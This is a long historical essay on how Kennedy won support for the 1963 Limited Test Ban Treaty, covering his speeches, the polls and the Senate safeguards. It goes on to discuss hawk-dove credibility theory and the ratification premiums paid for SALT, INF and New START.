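Bostdorff and Ferris call Kennedy's method "epideictic progression", from the ancient Greek term for ceremonial speaking that praises or blames. As they describe it, the speaker begins with a value the audience already holds, then splits it into a true version and a false one, a move they call dissociation. Someone who supports gun control might say that it offers "real security", which implies that the other side's security is false. The speaker moves from the most abstract idea to more specific ones, using each accepted step to support the next.

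Kennedy opened his *American University Commencement Address* (1963), delivered in Washington on 10 June, by defining peace, which suited an audience of graduates who expected to be taught something. He wanted a practical peace, made of separate agreements that served everyone who signed them, and he said that neighbours did not have to love each other to settle their disputes. He rejected a peace imposed by American weapons, the peace of the grave, and universal goodwill, which he left to "fantasies and fanatics". He argued that war made no sense between powers whose nuclear forces could survive an attack, so peace was "the necessary, rational end of rational men". An anticommunist could agree with everything up to this point, because Kennedy had asked listeners only to be realistic.

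Next he turned to the Soviet Union, beginning with an insult. He quoted a Soviet military text that accused American imperialists of planning a war of aggression. He called its claims baseless and added a line from Proverbs about the wicked fleeing when no one pursues them. Then he used the text to warn Americans against holding an equally distorted view of the other side. Communism was repugnant, he said, but the Russian people had achieved a great deal and had lost at least 20 million lives in the Second World War. He compared the destruction of their land to the devastation of the whole United States east of Chicago. He added that the two countries had never fought each other and that both would be destroyed within a day if they did.

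The drafts of the speech show that Kennedy and Sorensen chose carefully whom to blame. Bostdorff and Ferris found that an early version quoted Khrushchev on American monopoly capitalists. In the final speech, Kennedy said it was discouraging to think that Soviet leaders might believe what "their propagandists" wrote. Similarly, "the Soviet drive" to impose a system on others became "the Communist drive". The final wording still condemned communism for American listeners but did not criticize Khrushchev by name.

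Here Kennedy also answered people who thought the Soviets would break any treaty. He said that even the most hostile nations could be relied on to keep the obligations that served their own interest, and only those. People could therefore support the treaty without believing the Soviets were honest, as long as they believed the Soviets wanted to live.

Kennedy then asked his listeners to reconsider the cold war. He said nuclear powers had to avoid confrontations that left an adversary to choose between humiliation and nuclear war, which everyone could connect with Cuba. He described American weapons as carefully controlled and American forces as "disciplined in self-restraint". The United States, he said, could "seek a relaxation of tensions without relaxing our guard" and did not need threats to prove its resolve. He promised not to make any deal at the allies' expense. Bostdorff and Ferris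 note that he added explicit reassurances about Western Europe and West Berlin during drafting.

Eisenhower opened his 1953 speech with the size of the American arsenal. Kennedy left strength until late and said much less about it, which he could do because he was speaking eight months after the missile crisis. His sentence about relaxing tensions also presented restraint as a sign of strength, because only a country sure of its defences can stop making threats.

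He made his two announcements only after this. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would soon hold high-level talks in Moscow, aimed at early agreement on a comprehensive test ban. The United States would also not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He spent a few sentences on each, then turned to freedom at home and told the government and citizens to protect the rights of all Americans. He was preparing his listeners for the national address on civil rights he gave the next day.

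Kennedy pledged to stop atmospheric tests first but reserved the right to resume them if any other country tested, and that condition mattered a great deal at home. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) reviewed more than 500 surveys on nuclear issues and found that Americans supported a mutual halt but rejected a unilateral one. Confusion between the two had hurt Adlai Stevenson in 1956. As the Democratic candidate, he proposed ending large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviets would have to do the same, and Eisenhower attacked the proposal as one-sided. Kennedy also gave up little at the time of his pledge, because American scientists had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962.

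A close reading of this kind can show how Kennedy arranged his case, but not how many listeners accepted each step of it. Bostdorff and Ferris offer no survey of people before and after they heard the speech.

### Praise in Moscow, little notice at home

The Soviet authorities broadcast the speech in translation almost without interruption and let their newspapers print it in full. Soon afterwards they stopped jamming Western radio stations, for the first time in fifteen years. When the American envoy Averell Harriman met Khrushchev in Moscow on 26 July, Khrushchev called it the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He hoped Kennedy would build on it and predicted that it would benefit Kennedy personally.

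In his *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency* (1963), Edward R. Murrow told Kennedy that France was the only country where the consensus reaction was negative. Most French papers rejected what they saw as an attempt by the two big powers to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Indian papers were full of praise. A Ghanaian paper liked the conciliatory tone but expected many readers to giggle at the claim that communism was the main cause of world tension.

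Americans paid less attention. The New York Times and the columnist Walter Lippmann approved, but some Republicans in Congress called the speech "a dreadful mistake", and the Columbus Dispatch described it as an "appeasement cue". Biographers of Kennedy report that the White House received 896 letters about the speech over the following week, nearly all of them favourable, while more than 28,000 people wrote about a bill on freight rates. Mail measures how strongly a few people feel, so the count is weak evidence of what the rest of the country thought, but it gives little reason to think the speech had transformed public opinion. Part of the reason was that civil rights dominated the news after 11 June, when Governor George Wallace tried to keep two Black students out of the University of Alabama and Kennedy took control of the state's National Guard.

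At the end of June, Kennedy toured Western Europe to reassure allies, and anticommunists at home, that he would not trade away their interests. In West Berlin he got carried away and attacked communism so harshly that he seemed to contradict what he had said at American University. Khrushchev chose to respond to the earlier speech, and on 2 July, in East Berlin, he announced that he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

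The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made the best-known case that the speech led to these events. In a 1967 article he called them "the Kennedy experiment", a test of whether one side can reduce tension by making small gestures and waiting for the other to reciprocate. After Kennedy's pledge on testing, the Soviets stopped jamming Western broadcasts and dropped their opposition to UN observers in Yemen, and the Americans dropped an objection to Hungary's standing at the UN. A hotline between the capitals followed, then the treaty, and in the autumn a sale of American wheat. It is less clear what caused these steps. Bostdorff and Ferris cite later evidence that Khrushchev had already decided to accept a limited ban when Kennedy spoke, and was waiting until he had dealt with opponents in Moscow and objections from China. The Americans had also been offering that ban for months. So the most important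 Soviet step, accepting the ban, was probably not a response to the speech, although the speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to take.

### "Safer by far": the address of 26 July

Negotiators in Moscow initialled the treaty on 25 July. Kennedy explained it on television the next evening in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). In June he had asked Americans to change their attitudes, but now he needed their support within two months, and he gave them reasons they could accept without changing their attitudes.

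Kennedy began by stressing the treaty's limits. It would not reduce stockpiles, stop the production of weapons or restrict their use in war, and any country could withdraw if events threatened its supreme interests. It allowed underground tests and banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police". American instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. This answered the problem of cheating better than his argument in June had, because it relied on detection equipment rather than a theory of what hostile nations will do.

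He then gave four reasons for signing. The treaty might reduce tension and lead to other agreements. It would reduce fallout, and he refused to treat the extra cancers as statistics, saying that even one malformed baby should concern everyone. It might slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Finally, it would do more for American security than unrestricted testing by both sides.

He developed this last reason at length, arguing that more weapons do not always make a country safer when its adversary is building them too. The Soviets had tested bigger bombs than the Americans, but the United States had deliberately chosen smaller and more mobile weapons. Nothing that other countries could test under the treaty, he said, would stop American forces from surviving an attack and destroying the attacker. He admitted that secret tests far out in space were possible, but anyone who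 wanted to learn from a small explosion could do so legally underground, and a large one would be hard to hide. A violator would therefore gain little and would lose the treaty. He concluded that the ban was "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race".

In terms of the inequality, he was claiming that *g* was small, that *r* and *h* were large, and that the Soviets could not cheat enough to matter. He went further in his message asking the Senate to approve the treaty, citing a government study that found that both sides' tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. He also said that the growth of the American arsenal had helped to persuade others that the time for a limit had come. Hawks could repeat this argument, since on this account the Soviets had agreed because the United States was strong.

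In July, Kennedy said almost nothing about the Russians' wartime losses and scientific achievements, which he had described in his June speech. He described Communists as people who exploited poverty and would go on doing so in Cuba, Berlin and Southeast Asia. He reminded viewers that he had told them three times in two and a half years that the country was on the verge of military confrontation with the Soviet Union. He also said that the agreement was "not a victory for one side" and reflected no concessions by anybody.

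Foreign governments edited the address to suit their own needs. According to a CIA survey of communist media, the Soviet news agency treated it favourably but left out the passages on the cold war. China, which had its own nuclear ambitions, published long excerpts with commentary arguing that only the West benefited, and accused Khrushchev of capitulation, much as Republicans were accusing Kennedy.

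### What the polls asked

A week before the Moscow talks, the pollster Louis Harris published a survey of American attitudes to a test ban agreement with the Russians. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) divided the supporters into those who approved outright and those who attached conditions.

| Attitude to a ban agreement, July 1963 | Share of the public |
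|---|---|
| Unqualified approval | 47% |
| Approval with conditions | 26% |
| Opposed | 17% |
| Not sure | 10% |

Most people who opposed the agreement thought Russia would break it. They accounted for 15 points of the 17% opposed. Only 2 points came from people who volunteered that the country could not be weak, the objection that a leader in Kennedy's position is supposed to fear most. Those who attached conditions mostly wanted inspection or proof that Russia would keep its word. The treaty addressed the worry about cheating directly, because it covered only tests that Americans could detect from a distance.

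Harris also found that 82% now favoured Kennedy's decision to resume testing in 1961 after the Soviets had done so, most often because they wanted to stay ahead of Russia. So the public supported both a ban and American tests if the ban failed. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the article, which suggests that Kennedy's party thought the numbers would help.

In August Gallup asked people whether they had heard or read about the agreement with Russia "to have a partial ban on the testing of nuclear weapons", and 77% had. Of those, 63% thought the Senate should approve it, 17% thought it should not, and 20% had no opinion, according to Graham's thesis. An excerpt that the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers compiled gives the split as 61%, 18% and 21%. By Graham's figures, about 49% of all respondents (77% × 63%) both knew of the treaty and wanted the Senate to approve it. Among the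 opponents, 60% said they did not trust the Russians.

Bostdorff and Ferris cite a later result of 76% in favour and 16% opposed, and histories of the treaty often mention a Harris figure of about 80% in September. Support probably rose somewhat over the summer, particularly among people who had wanted to see the terms first, but these figures cannot measure how much Kennedy gained because the earlier surveys asked different questions. In July, Harris asked about an agreement that did not yet exist. In August, Gallup asked how the Senate should vote, and put the question only to people who had heard of the treaty. The drop from 73% in the Harris survey to 63% in the Gallup survey therefore does not show that Kennedy lost ground after his television address.

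Graham found that opinion on arms control was fairly stable and that support of 60% or more usually influences policy, even against powerful opponents in the bureaucracy. He argues that support between 70% and 79% also deters politicians from challenging a decision. Kennedy did not think his treaty was in good shape in July, though by Graham's standard it should have been.

### The price in the Senate

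*John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the ratification campaign, quotes Kennedy as telling aides that getting the treaty through the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle". Under the two-thirds rule, 34 senators could defeat it if all 100 voted. Senators might listen to generals and weapons scientists more than to pollsters, and the best-known scientist opposing the treaty was Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb.

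On 30 July officials met to plan how to present military and scientific support for the treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30* records their agreement that the Senate committees had to hear the military's views. Because Teller's doubts had received so much publicity, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested polling Nobel Prize winners, a large majority of whom he expected to favour the treaty.

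Outside the government, Cousins helped to organise the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, chaired by James Wadsworth, who had negotiated for Eisenhower over the atomic energy agency. Kennedy met its leaders at the White House in early August. The committee recruited business leaders, clergy, scientists and trade unionists, and bought newspaper advertisements. Cousins later recalled that letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty when the committee started work. This fits Graham's observation that politicians often mistake the views of a politically active minority for those of the public. A senator who judged public opinion by his mail in early August might have thought that voting for the treaty was dangerous, even though polls had shown a comfortable majority for a ban.

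The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw military disadvantages in the treaty. Their statement of 12 August, listed in the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*, noted these concerns but supported ratification. They made their support conditional on four programmes, which became known as the safeguards. Kennedy repeated all four in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), dated 10 September and released the next day.

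| What the Joint Chiefs asked for | What Kennedy promised the Senate |
|---|---|
| A comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests | To carry these tests forward "vigorously and diligently", with the staff, equipment and money they needed |
| Modern nuclear weapons laboratories | To keep strong laboratories in a vigorous programme of weapons development |
| The ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly | To stay ready to resume, and to do so at once if Soviet tests violated the treaty |
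| Better detection of violations, and better knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | To expand and improve detection facilities as required |

Critics feared that good scientists would leave the laboratories if they had nothing to test. One speaker in the Senate debate, transcribed in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, answered that the laboratories had stayed efficient and added staff during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. He added that the Americans had resumed testing underground about two weeks after the Soviets broke the moratorium.

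Kennedy gave four further assurances in the letter, each aimed at a particular worry. The treaty would not limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the country or its allies, a point Eisenhower had raised with the Senate committee in August. If anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, the United States would take "all necessary action". East Germany's signature would not amount to American recognition of its government. The United States would keep developing nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and would seek international agreement to use them above ground if that became practical. Only the last assurance had much to do with testing. Kennedy included the Cuban and German ones because some senators would hold those issues against any agreement with Moscow.

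Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, who led the Democrats and Republicans in the Senate, suggested the letter to Kennedy on 9 September. The debate opened that day, as NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported. Kennedy said that his officials had already made adequate statements on all these matters and that he was merely restating them, which was largely true in substance. But he had now made the promises himself, and he called them "unqualified and unequivocal". A senator who voted for the treaty could point to them if a hawkish voter asked why.

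At *The President's News Conference* (1963) of 12 September, Kennedy praised both men for their speeches supporting the treaty. More than 90 governments had signed it by then, so a defeat would also have left the United States outside an agreement it had negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reports that the Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19 and defeated the reservations that opponents had proposed. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so opponents would have had to win over 15 of the 80 to stop it.

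### What the country gave up, and what it kept

Kennedy told viewers in July that the treaty contained no concessions, but by the definitions used here it contained a modest one. The United States agreed to stop a kind of testing that it had carried out on a large scale the year before, that its military wanted to keep, and that the Soviet Union wanted it to stop. The concession was modest because American planners had already decided that they did not need bombs as large as the biggest Soviet ones, designers could do much of their work underground, and the Soviets accepted the same limit.

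Both governments also kept the right to test underground, which Kennedy had offered to give up in June when he spoke of a comprehensive ban. They could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not yet reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They had reduced their demand to seven visits a year, but Khrushchev offered two or three. According to the JFK Library, the Soviets feared inspectors would discover how far they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver. On television Kennedy blamed the failure on Soviet unwillingness to accept inspection, which was accurate but incomplete. A comprehensive ban with few inspections would also have been very hard to get through the Senate, because it would have revived the fear of cheating and stopped the weapons laboratories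 from testing.

The negotiators left out underground tests, which made the treaty easier to verify and much easier to win support for, but also took away most of its power to restrain the arms race. The United States carried out well over half of its nuclear tests after 1963, all of them underground. But fallout from American, British and Soviet testing dropped sharply, which was what many of the protesters had wanted most.

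Opponents of the treaty were right that it would not stop the Soviets from improving their weapons. Supporters could reply that it did not stop the Americans either, which is why the Joint Chiefs could tolerate it. That is also the reason to be careful about calling the vote a triumph of persuasion, since the Senate never had to decide whether it would accept an end to nuclear testing.

### Why eighty senators voted yes

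At least four things could have caused this result: Kennedy's speech in June, the missile crisis, the summer's campaign and the safeguards. Wenger and Gerber (1999), in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, stress Kennedy's persistence from his first days in office. Without that persistence there would have been no treaty to vote on, but it does not explain the margin of the vote.

The American University speech probably had its smallest effect on American voters. In April 1957, 64% of Americans told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to do so. A year later, when Gallup asked simply whether the United States should stop, 60% said no. Most Americans had thus accepted a mutual ban in principle six years before the speech. Graham also found that public attitudes respond more to events than to pressure from leaders, which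 gives reason to doubt that any one speech would have had a large effect. The speech did more in Moscow, where it gave Khrushchev something to show his colleagues, and it publicly committed Kennedy to an agreement before his own departments could object.

The missile crisis is a stronger candidate. It made the danger of war vivid and gave Kennedy a reputation for firmness. Because the public believed he had just made Khrushchev back down, he could talk about Soviet suffering with less risk. But the crisis had not softened everyone, as Buckley's column shows. Its effect is also difficult to isolate, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about a mutual ban shortly before and after the crisis.

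To help the treaty, the campaign had to make senators aware of the support that already existed and let them hear from respectable people who shared it, but it did not have to convert the country. The Cambridge thesis credits the campaign with making peaceful coexistence a popular position, and it may well have done so among people who had never thought about the subject. In his July address, Kennedy built his case around terms that answered the objection people actually raised, that the Russians would cheat. Nobody tested the address against a different one, but its argument matched the objections Harris had recorded closely enough that it probably helped to hold the qualified supporters.

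The safeguards best explain why the Joint Chiefs consented, because the Chiefs explicitly asked for them. They were an odd concession, since Kennedy was partly promising to continue what the government was already doing. Underground testing was under way, and the laboratories would have stayed open anyway. But the commitments to expand detection and stay ready for atmospheric tests were new burdens, and the promise to test "vigorously" made it harder for him or a successor to slow testing later.

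No one knows how many votes this won. Mansfield and Dirksen knew the senators better than anyone, and they still thought Kennedy should put the assurances in writing even though the polls favoured him. They may only have wanted a larger majority. But if the Chiefs had testified against the treaty, the country's most senior officers would have been helping its opponents persuade the 15 more senators they needed that the president was taking a risk with national defence.

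## Hawks, doves and the price of ratification

Kennedy gave the Senate eight written assurances to secure a treaty that most Americans already supported. Nine years later the Senate approved Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and Nixon himself wanted most of the weapons his generals sought in return. Both presidents said their treaties served American security. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that the concessions needed to ratify such an agreement depend heavily on which leader is seeking it. A leader seen as too fond of deals has to concede more than one who seems to dislike them.

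### Why a hawk's word counts for more

Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi's 1998 article "When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?" gives the standard version of this argument. Nixon had built his career on anticommunism before he visited Beijing in 1972. Voters suspect that a dove might propose a deal with a rival in any conditions. A hawk would rather confront the rival, so when a hawk proposes a deal, voters infer that conditions must be right.

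Some invented numbers show how far apart the two leaders can end up. Suppose voters start by thinking there is a 0.4 chance that a deal would be wise. They expect a hawk to propose 80% of wise deals and 10% of unwise ones, and a dove to propose 95% of wise deals and 70% of unwise ones. After the hawk's proposal, the chance that the deal is wise becomes

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 0.84.

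After the dove's proposal it is

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.38 / 0.80 ≈ 0.48.

Even if the two leaders gave the same speech, the dove's audience still thinks the deal is slightly more likely than not to be a mistake. To leave voters as confident in the deal as the hawk does, the dove would need an audience that was already about 80% sure of its merits before the announcement.

The hawk earns this credibility by passing up one wise deal in five, compared with one in twenty for the dove. That credibility would weaken if voters came to expect the hawk to sign 70% of unwise deals as well, because they would then put the probability that a deal proposed by the hawk was wise at 0.43. Kreps and her co-authors also note that the labels would lose their meaning if hawks regularly behaved like doves.

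In 2005 Kenneth Schultz, one of those co-authors, had given an electoral reason for the hawk's advantage. Diplomacy moves a hawk toward the political centre, which may win votes, whereas a dove may have to sound tougher to get there. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the hawk's advantage in survey experiments published in 2019. Goldfien cites these experiments among several studies that found more support at home for cooperation when a hawk carried it out. In a 2022 article, Mattes and Weeks looked at the public in the rival country, where a foreign dove seems better than a foreign hawk at winning people over to diplomacy.

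A survey can tell respondents that a president is a hawk, but real voters have to judge this for themselves, often while the president's opponents dispute it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that hawks have an advantage than of how much it helped any particular president.

### Reagan and the INF treaty

Ronald Reagan had one of the most useful records of any president for this purpose. Anticommunism had brought him into politics, and in 1976 he challenged President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination by attacking détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Miller (1984) recounts in *Politics over Promise* that Ford stopped using the word and put a nearly finished missile treaty on hold, a decision he later regretted. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, Reagan called détente a one-way street.

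Reagan's televised address of 16 January 1984 had a different tone. He said that the United States was in its strongest position in years to establish a working relationship with the Soviet Union, which made his military build-up a reason for talking. He said he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons, and he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had a good deal in common. When Kennedy spoke about the humanity of the Russians in 1963, an Ohio newspaper took this as appeasement. Reagan was running for re-election when he spoke, and he evidently did not expect the speech to lose him votes.

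The Soviets had suspended arms talks a few weeks earlier, and the speech produced no agreement. Progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the Americans 846.

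At the signing Reagan recited a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev complained, to laughter, that he repeated it at every meeting. With the proverb, Reagan acknowledged that Moscow might cheat and offered inspection as the answer. Carter had said something similar in 1979, when he assured Congress that his own missile treaty did not rest on trust, because American satellites and other intelligence would check compliance. Opponents still argued that the Soviets would cheat. The comparison is imperfect because Reagan's treaty had stronger inspection. But hardly anyone suspected Reagan of wanting to believe the Soviets, an advantage that no drafting could have given Carter.

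Some conservative activists still attacked Reagan as a dupe of Moscow. A hawk can survive such attacks more easily than a dove because the attackers have few alternatives. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig made this point in 1972. He predicted trouble from right-wing Republicans over Nixon's missile agreements but added that they had "nowhere else to go". The Senate approved the INF treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Judging by the percentages Kreps and colleagues give for each party, four Republicans and one Democrat voted against it.

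Goldfien notes that approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose sharply once he engaged with Moscow more vigorously. But Carter dealt with a Soviet government that invaded Afghanistan, while Reagan dealt with a very different one that agreed to withdraw. Shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty in 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably, and 60% thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. Some of the support for Reagan's treaty was therefore support for Gorbachev.

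The United States did make a concession in the treaty by giving up modern missiles in Europe that Moscow badly wanted removed. The concession was small, given that the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles. Reagan had also spent years building other weapons, so hawkish senators had less to demand. His build-up worked like a side payment made to them in advance, although he would have wanted it without any treaty.

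### Why Gorbachev did not need a hawk's record

Gorbachev was a dove and acted like one. He replaced the veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and promoted officials who favoured cooperation. According to Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, Gorbachev saw no need to explain the full direction of his foreign policy to the people. That approach would have been dangerous for an American president already suspected of softness, but Gorbachev could take it because voters could not remove him.

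Goldfien argues that each leader's reputation also made him attractive to the other. A foreign government negotiating with a democracy wants to know whether an agreement will survive that country's domestic politics, so a hawk is the safer partner. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what the left only talked about. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that the most important thing about Reagan was that the American people trusted him. Reagan had no similar worry about Soviet public opinion. He wanted a partner willing to make concessions, and he saw one in Gorbachev.

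The same pairing appears in the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, was such a hard-liner that many Israelis assumed he would hand back the Sinai peninsula only if he had no choice. Just before parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75% of Israelis supported them. Anwar Sadat, who ruled Egypt without facing competitive elections, continued the talks after more than one of his foreign ministers resigned in protest.

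The two rivalries differed in geography, balance of power and the subject of dispute, so any one of those factors is less likely to explain both outcomes. But Goldfien chose two successes. Measuring how much the pairing helps would also require counting the hawks and doves who tried and failed, which he leaves to later research. A hawk's credibility also produces nothing until there is a deal to sign, as in Reagan's first term.

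### What a dove has to buy

A dovish president lacks Reagan's credibility as a hawk and faces democratic constraints that Gorbachev did not. Kreps and colleagues argue that such a president can still get a treaty through the Senate by offering what they call a ratification premium, usually military spending that the treaty does not cover.

They set out the reasoning in a model with three people. A president negotiates the treaty, and a pivotal senator casts the vote that completes the two-thirds majority. An endorser, a senator who specialises in defence, can tell colleagues whether the treaty is safe. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will comply, but the pivotal senator can only estimate the chances.

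All three care about the resources left over for civilian use and about the country's position against its rival. Each person's satisfaction is

U = (1 − *m*) + γ × *m* / (*m* + *f*),

where *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, *f* is the rival's share, and γ (gamma) is the weight this person puts on doing better than the rival. Hawks have a high γ and doves a low one.

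The president first decides what cuts to propose. The rival accepts if the cuts are deep enough. The endorser then supports the treaty or stays silent, and the pivotal senator votes. A president who loses the vote suffers politically, while senators from the other party may gain from defeating him.

Most presidents in the model have no credibility problem. A very hawkish one refuses every treaty the rival would accept. More moderate presidents will sign if the rival is going to comply, but would never cut their own forces if it were going to cheat, so their signature is enough to reassure the senator. Credibility becomes a problem when a president is so dovish that he would like to cut military spending whatever the rival does.

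Putting invented numbers into the formula shows why. The country spends 0.3 of its resources on the military and its rival spends 0.2. The rival will accept only a treaty that brings both down to 0.15. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.2.

| | γ | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President (a dove) | 0.85 | 1.210 | 1.275 | 1.214 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.4 | 1.540 | 1.550 | 1.450 |
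| Endorser (a hawk) | 1.8 | 1.780 | 1.750 | 1.621 |

This president prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, so his signature is no evidence that the rival will comply. The pivotal senator wants the treaty only if the rival complies and, without further guidance, would need to be 90% sure of compliance to vote yes. The endorser knows whether the rival will comply but dislikes the treaty either way, so has no reason to reassure anyone.

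The president can change this by offering the endorser a concession. If the rival is going to comply, the endorser loses only 0.03 from the treaty and will support it in return for a concession worth that much. If the rival is going to cheat, the endorser loses about 0.16 and will demand a larger concession. When the endorser accepts a small one, the pivotal senator can therefore infer that the endorser knows the treaty is safe, because an endorser who cares about defence would otherwise demand more. The president gains 0.065 from a treaty that works, so he still benefits after giving up 0.03.

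An endorsement can therefore still be informative when everyone knows that the president granted a favour in exchange for it. But the argument holds only if the other senators see the favour, since they would learn nothing from a secret one about whether the treaty was safe.

Winning over the pivotal senator directly would take a larger offer. Because that senator does not know whether the rival will comply, the offer would have to be so generous that a president with a bad treaty would be unwilling to match it. In the mathematical appendix, Kreps and colleagues also show that more dovish presidents propose deeper cuts and make larger offers to secure them. The best bargain is the cut that someone with a γ halfway between the president's and the endorser's would choose.

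In the earlier calculation about hawks and doves, a dove's proposal left voters 48% confident that the deal was wise. Suppose a hawkish senator would endorse 80% of wise deals and 10% of unwise ones. That senator's endorsement would raise confidence in the dove's deal to about 88%, slightly higher than when a hawk proposed the deal without an endorsement.

Partisanship increases the concessions a president must make to win ratification. In the model, a senator who gains from the president's defeat behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no party loyalty. As the parties move apart, dovish presidents have to concede more to get shallower cuts ratified, and some will avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, which do not need its two-thirds vote.

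### What Nixon and Carter paid

Kreps and her co-authors list fifteen major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate approved them all, with no more than six senators voting against any of them. It did not vote on two of the nine, signed in the 1970s, until 1990. Democratic presidents signed the other six. Carter withdrew one, and in 1999 the Senate rejected another, a complete ban on nuclear tests, by 51 votes to 48. With so few agreements, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance, so the bargaining behind the votes is better evidence.

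Nixon's 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, limited missile defences and temporarily capped the number of missiles. His defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs demanded new weapons in return, and he agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had been determined to take these steps anyway, and Nixon had requested extra money for Trident before he concluded the agreements. Henry Jackson, a Democrat and the most influential hawk in the Senate, settled for an amendment that required equal limits in the next treaty.

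Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. He had promised in his inaugural address to move toward eliminating all nuclear weapons, and had then cancelled the B-1 bomber. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the cancellation "politically costly" because people took it as evidence of softness. The Joint Chiefs came to support the treaty fairly easily, but Carter still needed the backing of a senator whom others trusted on defence. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who was planning to run for president, also opposed it.

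Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia, offered to support the SALT II treaty in exchange for a bigger defence budget. In August 1979, he and two colleagues asked for annual increases of at least 4 to 5% after inflation. Carter had requested 3%. He resisted for months, partly because liberal senators objected that the extra weapons would violate the spirit of the treaty, but in December he announced an increase of about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter asked the Senate to stop considering the treaty.

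Nunn fits the model only loosely. In the model, the endorser who has to be won over with concessions is more hawkish than the pivotal senator, but Nunn stood slightly to the pivotal senator's left on a scale based on voting records. His influence came from his reputation on defence, which a general left-right scale measures poorly. The Senate never voted, so nobody can be sure that he would have brought enough colleagues with him. Still, his demands show a real difference between the two presidents, since Carter's critics asked for more than he wanted to give, while Nixon's asked mostly for what he already planned.

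### Obama and New START

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He said this might not happen in his lifetime, and the country would keep a "safe, secure and effective" arsenal for as long as such weapons existed. Reagan had also said repeatedly that he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but the goal alarmed some people when it came from Obama, despite his assurance about the arsenal. Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator, argued during the debate over Obama's treaty that someone who believed in going to zero could not be an effective negotiator.

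New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200, and the Senate had approved it unanimously. By some counts Bush's treaty cut deeper, because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry. Bush's treaty had no inspection system of its own, and John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called it flimsy. The Bush administration answered such complaints with little more than assurances. Given this precedent, Obama expected the Senate to approve New START easily.

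Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve New START, and Republican senators effectively left the negotiating to Jon Kyl of Arizona, a long-standing opponent of arms control treaties. Officials contacted Kyl at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. After Republicans made large gains in that year's midterm elections, he added $4.1 billion, which brought the ten-year total to about $85 billion. Kyl turned against the treaty anyway. Obama kept the funding offer in place, and Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, endorsed the treaty. Former Republican secretaries of state also supported it, and Obama wrote to senators that it would not limit missile defence.

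Obama borrowed Reagan's proverb, "trust, but verify". In a weekly address that November, he said that senators who blocked the treaty wanted to trust without verifying, because American inspections in Russia had ended when an earlier treaty expired in 2009. His point was fair, but a good line may achieve little on its own. In December the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with about a third of the Republicans in favour. Seven senators could have defeated it by switching sides, compared with 28 for the INF treaty.

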